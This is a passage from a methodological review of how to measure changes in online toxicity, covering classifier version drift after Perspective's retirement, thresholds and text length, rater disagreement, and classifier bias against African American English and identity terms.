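They criticize Perspective more harshly than their evidence would let them criticize its rivals. They explain that Jigsaw published much more about its model than its commercial competitors did, so the model's failures are easier to find.

Detoxify is well suited to comparisons over time because a researcher can run exactly the same model in five years. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) offer another open classifier, which they used to study 89.6 million tweets. It does better than Perspective on the Civil Comments test set. Neither Detoxify nor this classifier is suitable if a study measures something very different from toxicity as Jigsaw defines it. A researcher studying a language model should avoid any classifier that was used to train or filter it, since the model may have learned to produce text that the classifier scores as less toxic.

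*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) compared five variants of Detoxify with Jev and Laya, two newer models that take instructions in plain language but return a choice or a probability instead of text. The test sets were 14,046 tweets from OLID, a collection labelled for offensive language, and 14,123 social media posts from HateXplain, which people had labelled offensive or normal. A post counted as offensive if any of its Detoxify category scores exceeded 0.5. In some runs, Jev and Laya also received the five most similar posts from the same collection, along with their human labels.

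| Model | OLID accuracy | OLID F1 | HateXplain accuracy | HateXplain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify original | 79.7% | 64.3% | 58.2% | 57.0% |
| Detoxify original-small | 79.5% | 62.7% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Detoxify unbiased | 80.6% | 64.4% | 57.9% | 56.3% |
| Detoxify unbiased-small | 80.0% | 61.6% | 58.4% | 54.3% |
| Detoxify multilingual | 81.0% | 65.7% | 57.6% | 56.7% |
| Jev | 74.4% | 66.1% | 59.8% | 65.5% |
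| Jev with examples | 73.5% | 63.3% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Laya | 72.6% | 50.8% | 59.6% | 11.3% |
| Laya with examples | 59.6% | 56.6% | 56.0% | 57.7% |

The choice among the Detoxify variants makes little difference here. Their accuracy differs by less than 2 percentage points within each test set, while every variant is at least 20 points less accurate on HateXplain than on OLID. The published figures imply that between 57% and 59% of the HateXplain posts were normal, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have been about as accurate on them as Detoxify. A researcher who compared tweets like those in OLID with posts like those in HateXplain would have very different error rates for the two groups.

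Laya's results show how much a prompt can matter. In a separate test, Mazzoni and Failla asked it for the probability that a post was offensive and counted every post above 0.5 as offensive. On HateXplain, adding the five examples to the prompt lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 43.3% and AUC from 0.604 to 0.515, which is close to guessing, even though F1 rose from 57.3% to 59.3%. These figures imply that the share of posts Laya flagged rose from about 60% to about 97%. If a researcher changed the prompt this way halfway through a study, the effect would hide almost any real trend.

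### Keeping the version fixed

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and said it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how this retraining affected published results by rescoring the same texts.

Pozzobon and colleagues began with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020 to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. Gehman's team had used Perspective to select 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, and had split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 in the 2020 scores to 11,676 in the February 2023 scores. Pozzobon and colleagues report a net fall of 49%, although these counts give 46%. About 10,000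 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The number of full sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

The newer version seems to have been better. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several prompts with unusual compound swear words rose from around 0.1 to around 0.8.

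But even an update that improves the classifier invalidates a comparison if the old version scored one side and the new version the other, because their error rates differ. The share of prompts flagged in RealToxicityPrompts fell from 22% to 12% when the same prompts were scored with the newer version. A researcher who had scored one collection in 2020 and an equally toxic one in 2023 might have reported that toxicity had nearly halved. Multiplying the later figure by a constant would not fix this, because the update affected some kinds of text, such as those with foreign names or technical terms, much more than others. The only safe remedy is to rescore both collections with one version.

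The same update would probably have had a smaller effect on a random sample of comments. High scores are rare in ordinary web text, so when Gehman and colleagues selected 25,000 sentences with scores in the top quarter of the range, they included many that the 2020 version had scored too high. Almost any other classifier would give some of these a lower score.

Smaller changes can still alter conclusions, as Pozzobon and colleagues found with HELM, a Stanford benchmark that kept the original scores of older language models as it added new ones. In its toxicity test, each model writes five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, and the main result is the share that Perspective scores as toxic. The researchers rescored the outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark had been running for about six months. The share changed for 13 of the 37 models, but not for the most recently added ones, and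 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% toxic and moved from 35th to 23rd place (first is least toxic), because many models had nearly the same result.

An update can also make a new method look better than an old one. Researchers developing ways to make language models less toxic often compare their results with published figures for earlier methods. A common measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest score among a model's 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. This figure dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% for a method called UDDIA when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its outputs a few months after publication. A second team that produced the same outputs in 2023 would have seemed to beat UDDIA by 9.6 points.

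Rescoring the continuations but not the prompts creates another problem. Studies with RealToxicityPrompts usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, as classified by their 2020 scores. The "toxic" group then still includes the prompts about the football club and the arthropods, which are unlikely to provoke a toxic continuation. When Pozzobon and colleagues sorted the prompts by new scores as well, the measured toxicity of the models rose, especially after toxic prompts.

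### What the score archive can rescue

Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore texts with it. Hartmann and colleagues therefore scored 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and released the results. The archive has scores for about 5.9 million texts, including almost 2 million from Civil Comments and 198,231 from RealToxicityPrompts. Another 4% or so of the texts have no score, mostly because Perspective does not support their language. Each record has scores for toxicity and five other attributes, the time of the request and an identifier for the text. The archive doesn't include the texts, so users have to get them from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

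With the archive, researchers can run Detoxify, or any later classifier, on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. For datasets with human labels, such as Civil Comments, they can also calculate Perspective's error rates as of mid-2026. Anyone who has old Perspective scores for one of these datasets can check how much those scores had changed by then.

Researchers can't use the archive of Perspective scores to continue a time series, because it has no scores for texts written in 2027. They also can't use it to recover earlier versions of Perspective or to verify a study whose texts it doesn't contain. Perspective gave no version number, so the time of each request is the only clue to which version produced a score. The archive itself may contain scores from more than one version. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to use it only as a fixed reference for historical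 comparison, and to rely on human labels or calibrated open classifiers for new work.

Researchers with an unfinished series can still rescore all of it before the service closes, provided their existing quota is large enough. In February 2026, Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access and higher quotas.

### Threshold, length, language and batch

Some settings change the flag rate as much as a new model would. Researchers measuring prevalence need a threshold or a corrected mean score, and they should choose it before looking at the results because a trend can depend on the threshold. Flagging a text when any of Detoxify's category scores exceeds 0.5 gives a flag rate at least as high as applying that threshold to the toxicity score alone. Perspective returns a score for the whole text and separate scores for sections of it. Pozzobon and colleagues found that HELM used the first section's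 score, while the original RealToxicityPrompts study used the score for the whole text.

The number of continuations a language model generates per prompt affects any measure of the most toxic one. If each continuation independently has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is about 10% with five and about 40% with 25. HELM uses five and the original study used 25, so their results aren't comparable.

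A change in text length can create a false trend because classifiers cut off long texts. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, a limit not mentioned in its documentation. Detoxify's models read at most 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a language model rewrites 400-character comments as 1,000-character ones, keeping the one insult in each but moving it to a random place. Perspective would process every insult in the originals but only about half of those in the new versions, so toxicity would seem to fall. Splitting long texts into pieces and taking the highest piece's score can cause the opposite error, because a longer text has more chances to exceed the threshold. If there are enough texts, comparing only those of similar length avoids both problems.

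The mix of languages has to stay constant as well. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that a moderator who relied on Perspective would act on four times as many tweets in German as in English translations of the same tweets. Suppose Perspective flags 2% of a forum's English posts and 8% of its equally toxic German ones. If German posts grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the flag rate rises from 2.6% to 3.8%, even though toxicity hasn't changed. Reporting each language separately would show that neither rate had changed.

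Detoxify scores each text separately, so the way texts are grouped should hardly affect its scores. An LLM labeler that gets twenty comments in one prompt may judge each by comparison with the others, so it could rate a mild insult as worse among polite comments than among threats. Putting only one comment in each prompt avoids this. Scoring texts from both sides of the comparison in random order during the same run is also wise, because if the provider changes the model partway through, the change will affect both sides about equally.

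### Scores close to 0 and 1

Detoxify gives most texts a score close to 0 and many clearly toxic ones a score close to 1, because its last step converts the logit, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1. A rise in the logit from 0 to 0.8 moves the score from 0.50 to 0.69, but the same rise from 5.3 to 6.1 moves the score only from 0.995 to 0.998.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how strong this effect is. Zhou had four open language models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each continue 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the results with Detoxify's original model. Three continuations by Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the four, scored between 0.9951 and 0.9978. They were a fictional murder threat, a football fan's rant about a losing team, and a description of passengers shouting at a driver. Most people would probably find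 the threat much worse than the rant, but their Detoxify scores hardly differ.

A forum's scores could therefore stay the same even if death threats replaced insults, provided the insults already scored 0.99. The average score has the opposite weakness, because a few texts can dominate it. In a pilot with 2,000 continuations by Qwen2.5-3B, the mean was 0.0027, so the scores added up to about 5.4. Six more continuations with scores near 1 would have doubled the mean.

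Statistics about the most toxic outputs are especially sensitive to the scale of the scores. Zhou studied the tail index, which describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. A positive index means they become rarer slowly, zero means they do so exponentially, and a negative index means there is an upper limit. With the raw scores, the top 5% of each model's outputs gave an index between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggests a very heavy tail. But the top 1% of Mistral-Nemo's outputs gave −1.01, because so many scores were crowded just below 1. After Zhou converted the scores back to logits, the index for the top 1% was between −0.18 and 0 for all four models, which shows that the heavy tails had come from the scale of the scores.

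Two other false findings came from too little data and the choice of cutoff. In the pilot, adding random noise to Qwen's input seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97, but only 100 outputs were above the cutoff. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Later, two models appeared to differ at only one of five cutoffs. Zhou concludes that the tail index did not distinguish the models. This is weak evidence that their tails are alike, because only one pair was similar enough in average toxicity for a fair test, and that test had less than a 50% chance of detecting the smallest difference he was looking for.

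Converting scores to logits spreads out the crowded values, but it can't add a distinction that the classifier doesn't make. If Detoxify scores a rant above a threat, the rant will also have the higher logit. Mean logits are also a poor measure of prevalence, because a harmless text whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the mean about as much as a text whose score rises from 0.50 to 0.67. A researcher who wants to know whether the worst comments are getting worse should have people rate the severity of a sample of flagged texts from each side of the comparison.

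### What to record

Repeating a Detoxify run requires the variant's name, the library version and a saved copy of the model file, because the file can change while the name stays the same. For an online service, the date of each request has to serve as the version number. Repeating a run with an LLM labeler also requires a record of the full prompt, including any examples, and of settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

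The study should state which score it used, the threshold and whether a score exactly on the threshold counts as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that the original RealToxicityPrompts study used "at least 0.5" in the paper but "above 0.5" in the code. The study should also report the maximum length, how it handled longer texts, any cleaning of the text and the language setting. Keeping the unrounded score of every text, with an identifier, lets others try a different threshold without running the classifier again. Keeping the texts as well, where the law and the platform's rules allow it, makes it possible to rescore them if the classifier becomes unavailable.

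A study that runs for months also needs a control set, a fixed group of texts that the researcher rescores with every new batch. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks such as HELM, and advise rescoring all older material if the control results change. With a classifier like Detoxify or Perspective, the check can detect very small changes, because the same text should get the same score every time, apart from rounding. LLM labelers can vary from run to run, so the researcher has to measure that variation first. The control set should include slurs, names, technical terms and every language in the study, because an update may change the scores of only some kinds of text.

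## What disagreement among raters does to a measured change

After fixing the classifier, the threshold and every other setting, researchers still have to decide whose judgement of toxicity to measure. Raters often disagree about a comment, and a majority vote produces one label without resolving the disagreement.

Experienced moderators also disagree. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites research on a popular Reddit forum whose moderators disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts. It also cites a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

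*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traces disagreement to the rater, the text and the context. Context can greatly change how many comments raters call toxic. The original Civil Comments raters called 7.2% of a set of 9,903 replies toxic, but according to Yue and Vance, raters who could see the comment each reply answered called only 1.2% toxic.

Some apparent disagreement disappears when raters discuss it. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxicity in context, raters first gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed the answers that differed, corrected errors and accepted that some different answers could both be right. After this review, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining differences came from different readings of a comment, and raters usually accepted the other reading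 as valid.

Raters can also agree that a post is bad but disagree about how bad it is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports disagreement on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, the raters were divided only between "hateful" and "offensive". Merging those two categories removes this disagreement, but if a researcher counts only hateful posts, the result depends on where each rater draws the line between them.

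### Who the raters are

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five contained swear words, and five were in African American English. The participants also answered questions about their identity, politics and attitudes.

Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the prejudiced posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Conservatives also found these posts less offensive than liberals did (−0.37), but they found the swearing more offensive (0.17). Race made a smaller difference. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59.

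Fifteen hand-picked posts can't show how large such gaps are in ordinary discussion. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six ratings per post. Raters with stronger racist beliefs again rated prejudiced posts lower, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive.

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) used 25,500 news comments from Civil Comments, two thirds of them chosen because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. Five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and five raters who were neither (the control group) judged each comment. On average the groups hardly differed. The odds of a toxic rating from the control group were 0.96 times those from LGBTQ raters, and the difference between the control group and African American raters was not statistically significant.

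Although these averages are similar, the groups' ratings of individual comments differed widely in both directions. On about 12% of comments, the African American raters' average differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the same was true of the LGBTQ raters. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, since two panels of five from the same group would also differ by a point on some comments. But 71% of the comments with such gaps mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the averages were equal. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters, but none of the control raters, rated as toxic a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour.

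In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts concerning eight groups. Half of the ratings came from members of the group in question. Members and non-members reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Non-members gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. Language models wrote the posts and the conversations around them, so 27.5% is not an estimate of disagreement over real discussions.

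Because these differences run in opposite directions, they can distort comparisons over time, whereas a constant excess in outsiders' ratings would cancel. For example, if a forum's arguments move from women's sport to immigration from Asia, raters from outside both groups might overstate toxicity in the first period and understate it in the second, compared with the people the comments are about. Toxicity would then seem to fall even if those people saw no change.

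### Inconsistency and lasting disagreement

Some disagreement arises because people don't always give the same answer twice. Gordon and colleagues measured this with 100,696 repeat ratings in the Civil Comments data. They define a rater's primary label as the answer that the rater would give most often if asked about the same comment many times. The flip rate, f, is the probability that any one answer differs from it. Two answers from the same person differ when exactly one of them is a flip, so

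share of repeat ratings that differ = 2f(1 − f)

Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, 29.1% of repeat ratings differed, which gives a flip rate of 17.6%. The average for the whole dataset was 12.2%.

A researcher can use the flip rate f to estimate how people would vote if they never flipped. If a share v of the votes is "toxic", the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is (v − f)/(1 − 2f). For a comment with 6 toxic votes out of 10 and a flip rate of 0.176, this is (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or about 65%. Roughly a third of people would still most often call the comment harmless if asked repeatedly.

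When Gordon and colleagues then tested a toxicity classifier against individual raters' primary labels instead of the majority verdict, its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The classifier found 83% of the comments that the majority called toxic, but matched only 50% of individual raters' toxic judgements. Even a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority verdict had an AUC of only 0.734, although one that returned the share of raters who object could do better.

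When the researchers left the flips in the data, the imaginary classifier's AUC was 0.697. Removing them raised it to 0.734, which recovered only a small part of the loss and suggests that most of the disagreement was lasting. The exact split between flips and lasting disagreement is uncertain, because another method of estimating the flip rate gave an AUC of 0.806.

Flips act mostly as unstructured error. If every comment had the same flip rate f, flips would multiply the difference in vote shares between two collections by 1 − 2f, or 0.76 at the average rate of 12.2%. But people flip more often on contested comments, so the error becomes structured if one collection has more of them.

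Taking the majority vote of several raters reduces the effect of flips. If every rater's primary label for a comment is "not toxic" and the flip rate is 12.2%, a single rater will wrongly call it toxic 12.2% of the time, a majority of three 4.1%, and a majority of five 1.5%.

Adding raters does not resolve lasting disagreement about a comment. Suppose 40% of people would always call a comment toxic and 60% never would. One randomly chosen rater would call it toxic 40% of the time. A majority would call it toxic 35% of the time with three raters, 32% with five, and about 2% with 101. The majority label becomes more reproducible as raters are added, but it no longer reflects the view of 40% of people.

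### How the number of votes changes a result

Yue and Vance calculated how these choices affect a relative finding, the reply risk ratio. Using 980,520 comment-reply pairs from Civil Comments, they divided the toxic share of replies to toxic comments by the toxic share of replies to civil ones.

| A comment counts as toxic if | Reply risk ratio |
|---|---|
| one randomly chosen rater says so | 1.63 |
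| most of three randomly chosen raters say so | 2.10 |
| at least half of all its raters say so | 2.39 |
| at least 30% of all its raters say so | 1.96 |
| at least 80% of all its raters say so | 3.72 |

Toxic comments get toxic replies more often than civil comments do under every definition of toxicity, but the size of the difference varies greatly. Someone who compared a forum labelled by one rater per comment with a forum labelled by ten might conclude that toxicity spreads more easily on the second, even if the two forums were identical. Some topics provoke both toxic comments and toxic replies, which contributes to the association that researchers often call contagion. About 36% of the association, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from differences between articles rather than within them.

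The ratio is lower with fewer raters because errors affect the labels of both the comment and its reply. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic, and 20% of replies to toxic comments and 8% of replies to civil ones are toxic. The true ratio is then 2.5. A rater with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05 who judges only the replies would call 18% and 10.2% of them toxic, a ratio of 1.76. If the rater also has to judge which comments are toxic, some comments end up in the wrong group, and the ratio falls to 1.43. Using a statistical model of the raters, Yue and Vance estimate that the majority label from infinitely many raters would give a ratio of about 2.8.

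Some of the ratio's increase with the vote threshold probably has the same cause, since one or two stray votes can't push a comment over a high threshold. The comments that pass a high threshold are also more clearly toxic and may provoke stronger replies. The ratio of 3.72 describes comments that nearly all raters object to, while 1.96 also covers many that most raters would accept, so 3.72 is not a more accurate estimate of the same thing.

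Letting raters see the comment being answered also changed the ratio, which rose from 2.48 to 3.36 on the 9,903 replies that a second set of raters judged this way.

The trend with reply depth is less sensitive to these choices. With a threshold of half the votes, toxicity in the raters' labels falls by 0.12 percentage points per reply level. On a 5% sample of the articles, it falls at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.8, so a reader who is easily offended and one who is hard to offend would both conclude that toxicity does not rise deeper in a thread. The fall is so small that, even with the raters' own labels, it is statistically significant in only 48% of samples of 100,000 comments.

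Single raters also get the direction of this trend right. Their kappa with the majority of a comment's other raters is only 0.43, but their labels show a fall of 0.08 points per level, compared with 0.12 for that majority. Yue and Vance attribute 65% of the difference to unstructured error.

Single raters are less reliable for measuring how toxicity changes with thread length. By their labels, the toxic share of a thread rises by 0.26 points each time its length doubles, while by the majority label of the other raters it rises by 0.10. Only 14% of that difference is unstructured. Single raters flag more comments than the majority does, and the extra ones are often borderline comments, which are more common in long threads.

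The higher figure isn't simply a mistake, because labels from one random rater per comment give, on average, the trend in the share of toxic votes. A randomly chosen rater calls a comment toxic with a probability equal to the share of all raters who would do so. A comment that 40% of raters would call toxic adds 0.4 to a measure based on vote shares and nothing to a count of majority verdicts. If such comments become more common, the share of toxic votes rises while the majority count stays the same.

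### When a trend holds only for some people

When two groups of people persistently disagree about what is toxic, they can see opposite trends in the same texts. In an invented example, a forum's prejudiced posts become rarer while posts with swearing become more common. Raters in group A call 90% of the prejudiced posts and 20% of those with swearing toxic. Raters in group B call half of each kind toxic. Neither group calls any other post toxic, and the two groups are the same size.

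| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced posts per 1,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Posts with swearing per 1,000 | 40 | 100 |
| Share of toxic votes in group A | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Share of toxic votes in group B | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Share of toxic votes overall | 5.6% | 5.6% |

A study that published only the overall figure would report no change, although toxicity fell by about a quarter in group A's ratings and rose by almost a third in group B's. That figure would also depend on the mix of raters recruited, showing a fall if more came from group A and a rise if more came from group B.

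A classifier trained on majority labels or overall vote shares can't show this. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes training a model instead on the labels of individual raters or of groups with similar views. In one such method, jury learning, the model predicts how each rater would vote, and the researcher chooses which raters' predicted votes to count.

Goyal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the labels from each of their three rater groups. The control group's classifier scored a comment that supported LGBT rights and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin at 0.52, while the LGBTQ raters' classifier scored it at 0.12. On the Civil Comments test set, the LGBTQ raters' classifier had the lowest AUC of the three (0.869, versus 0.903 for the control group's). But general raters labeled that test set, so the lower AUC may show only that LGBTQ raters judge differently.

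Suvarna and colleagues trained their classifiers on labels from members of the group that each post was about. A researcher could score both sides of a comparison with such a classifier and with an ordinary one, then check whether both show a change in the same direction.

Perspectivist models are weakest for the people whose views a majority label leaves out. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found larger errors for raters who often disagreed with others. The number of ratings a person had contributed made no detectable difference, so a lack of data on dissenting raters is probably not the main problem. A trend predicted for a minority group needs checking against its members' actual ratings.

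### Recomputing the change from individual votes

Researchers can find out whether disagreement affects a result only if they keep every vote, not just the majority label, along with a code for the rater and any information about the rater's group that they have permission to store. The Civil Comments votes are public, as are all 382,500 ratings from the three rater groups in Goyal and colleagues' study.

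Both sides of the comparison need the same number of votes per text. Suppose 8% of a forum's comments are toxic, and each rater flags 90% of these and 5% of the others. With one rater per comment, 11.8% get a toxic label. With three raters and a majority vote, 8.4% do. If a team used one rater per comment in the first year and a majority of three in the second, toxicity would seem to fall by more than a quarter. The number of votes can also vary within a dataset, because Jigsaw sent the more contested news comments to more raters. Drawing the same number of votes at random from every comment solves both problems.

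The next step is to recompute the change at several vote thresholds, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and for the plain share of toxic votes. With few raters, some thresholds require the same number of votes. About two thirds of the comments that Yue and Vance analysed have four raters, so any threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 requires at least two toxic votes for these comments. Researchers should also state how they treat ties, because a comment with two toxic votes out of four is toxic under "at least half" but not under "more than half".

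After that, the researcher repeats the calculation for each group of raters. If nobody recorded the raters' backgrounds, the researcher can group them by how they voted on a separate set of texts. Results for groups are less precise because they rest on fewer votes. In the invented forum, with 1,000 posts from each period and one vote per post from group A, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 points, more than the group's fall of 1.5 points. With 5,000 posts from each period, it would be 0.9 points. The researcher should also test the difference between the groups' trends directly, because a significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in another don't show that the groups differ.

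A study should report the size of the change under each definition of toxicity, not just say that the result was robust. For the reply risk ratio in Civil Comments, an accurate summary would be that toxic comments get toxic replies between 1.6 and 3.7 times as often as civil ones, depending on how many raters judge each comment and how many must object for it to count as toxic. If the sign of the change differs between thresholds or groups, the study should report that as its finding.

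### Can a contested concept be measured?

One might object that if people disagree this much about toxicity, there is no correct answer to measure. Hartmann and colleagues make a related criticism of Jigsaw's definition, which they think treats a reaction that depends on the reader as a property of the text.

The social-science approach to measurement that they describe offers a partial answer. Researchers start with a broad and often disputed concept, define an explicit construct from it, and then build an instrument to measure that construct. For example, "toxicity" is a disputed concept, and one construct based on it is "the share of adults in the United States who would call this comment rude and likely to make them leave the discussion, if they saw it on its own". People who disagree about toxicity can still agree on what that share is, and a random sample of raters can be used to estimate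 it. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want any successor to Perspective to state which construct it measures and for whom that construct holds.

A comparison also requires less agreement than an absolute measurement. Two people who put the toxic share of a forum at 3% and 15% can still agree that it has risen. The depth trend in Civil Comments, for example, has the same direction at every vote threshold.

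The objection is stronger when groups see opposite trends. The overall trend then depends on how much weight each group gets, and more data cannot settle that choice. Weighting groups by their share of the population gives a small group little influence, even if it is the target of most of the abuse. Goyal and colleagues favour using ratings from the people a comment is about. The choice should depend on the study's purpose. A platform that wants to know whether abuse is driving women away needs ratings from women, while a study of how civil a newspaper's comments seem to its readers needs ratings from a representative sample of those readers.

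## Dialect, identity terms and other texts that classifiers misread

Classifiers learn from raters' labels, including those from raters who misunderstood the text. They too often flag harmless posts in some dialects and harmless sentences about gay people or Muslims, and they miss insults that contain no rude words. These errors can create a false trend if one side of a comparison has more of these texts.

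### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a dialect that many African Americans and some other people use. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. AAE speakers understand both sentences as harmless.

Twitter accounts rarely state their owner's race or dialect, so the researchers estimated dialect from the words in each tweet. They used a model that Blodgett and others had built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with known locations. Blodgett's team had matched the tweets to census data to find which words are typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents.

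Sap and colleagues trained two classifiers on tweets that crowd workers had labelled. One used a dataset of 24,783 tweets that Thomas Davidson and others published in 2017, and the other used a dataset of about 100,000 tweets that Antigoni-Maria Founta and others published in 2018. The next table gives the false positive rates for each label and dialect. Each rate is the share of tweets that the classifier gave that label, out of all tweets in that dialect that raters had labelled differently.

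| Collection | Classifier's label | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson's | none | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta's | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta's | none | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers flagged harmless AAE tweets far more often than harmless white-aligned ones. Among tweets that raters had objected to, they missed white-aligned ones more often than AAE ones, although some of those white-aligned tweets in Founta's collection were spam.

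The gaps are probably smaller in ordinary tweets. Davidson's team collected tweets by searching for terms from a list of hate speech, and raters called 77% of them offensive. The harmless tweets in that collection are unusual because many contain a listed term. When Sap and colleagues applied the classifier to a general collection of 56 million tweets, the average probability of "offensive" was 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. Among users who had stated their race in a survey, it was 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white users. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the figures are evidence of bias only if the groups' tweets are equally toxic, which the researchers assumed. Perspective's scores were also higher for AAE, but the correlation was only 0.056 in random tweets, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections.

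False-positive rates measured against crowd labels can understate how often a classifier flags harmless text. If the raters and the classifier both mistake a harmless tweet in African American English for an offensive one, the tweet counts as a correct flag.

Sap and colleagues tested how raters contribute to this, using 1,351 tweets from the two collections. Crowd workers who saw only the text answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, compared with 33.1% when they also saw the tweet's likely dialect. The share who found the tweets offensive themselves fell from 26.9% to 23.2%, but the change in the average rating was not statistically significant. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) concludes from the experiment that part of the problem lies in the labelling rather than the text. However, the instructions also told workers that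 some words are harmless in AAE, so some may just have followed the hint.

Recruiting more Black raters would not necessarily solve this. In their later study of raters' attitudes, Sap and colleagues found that raters' race did not affect how they rated AAE posts. Raters who scored high on the scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call such posts racist.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) checked whether the bias was specific to certain datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and applied each one to 1.1 million tweets by users whose language Blodgett's model linked to African Americans and 14.5 million by users whose language it linked to white Americans. In 9 of 11 comparisons, the classifiers gave a negative label significantly more often to the black-aligned tweets.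 The largest gap was for the label "offensive", which was given to 17.3% of black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets.

Word choice explains some of these gaps. A form of the n-word that African Americans often use casually appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing this word, most gaps shrank and a few reversed. But among tweets with a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on Founta's data still labelled 7.4% of black-aligned and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech. Without human labels for these tweets, the researchers could not rule out that real differences in abuse contributed to the gaps.

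### Identity terms

Early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the Wikipedia comments used to train Jigsaw's model. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, so a comment with the word was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. If about 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in the test set, roughly 58% of comments with "gay" would be toxic, and a model that labelled every such comment toxic would be right more often than wrong.

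The researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained identity terms and were almost all harmless. For each term, they added enough passages to lower the toxic share of comments containing it to the overall toxic share, treating short and long comments separately. They then tested the model on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity terms into templates. The gaps between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, added together, fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce these gaps. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed.

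An overall AUC can hide this kind of bias, because comments about any one group are a small part of the test set. Borkan and colleagues therefore defined three AUCs for each group:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic comments that all mention the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares non-toxic comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. It is low if harmless comments about the group get high scores.
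- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with non-toxic comments that don't. It is low if the classifier misses attacks on the group.

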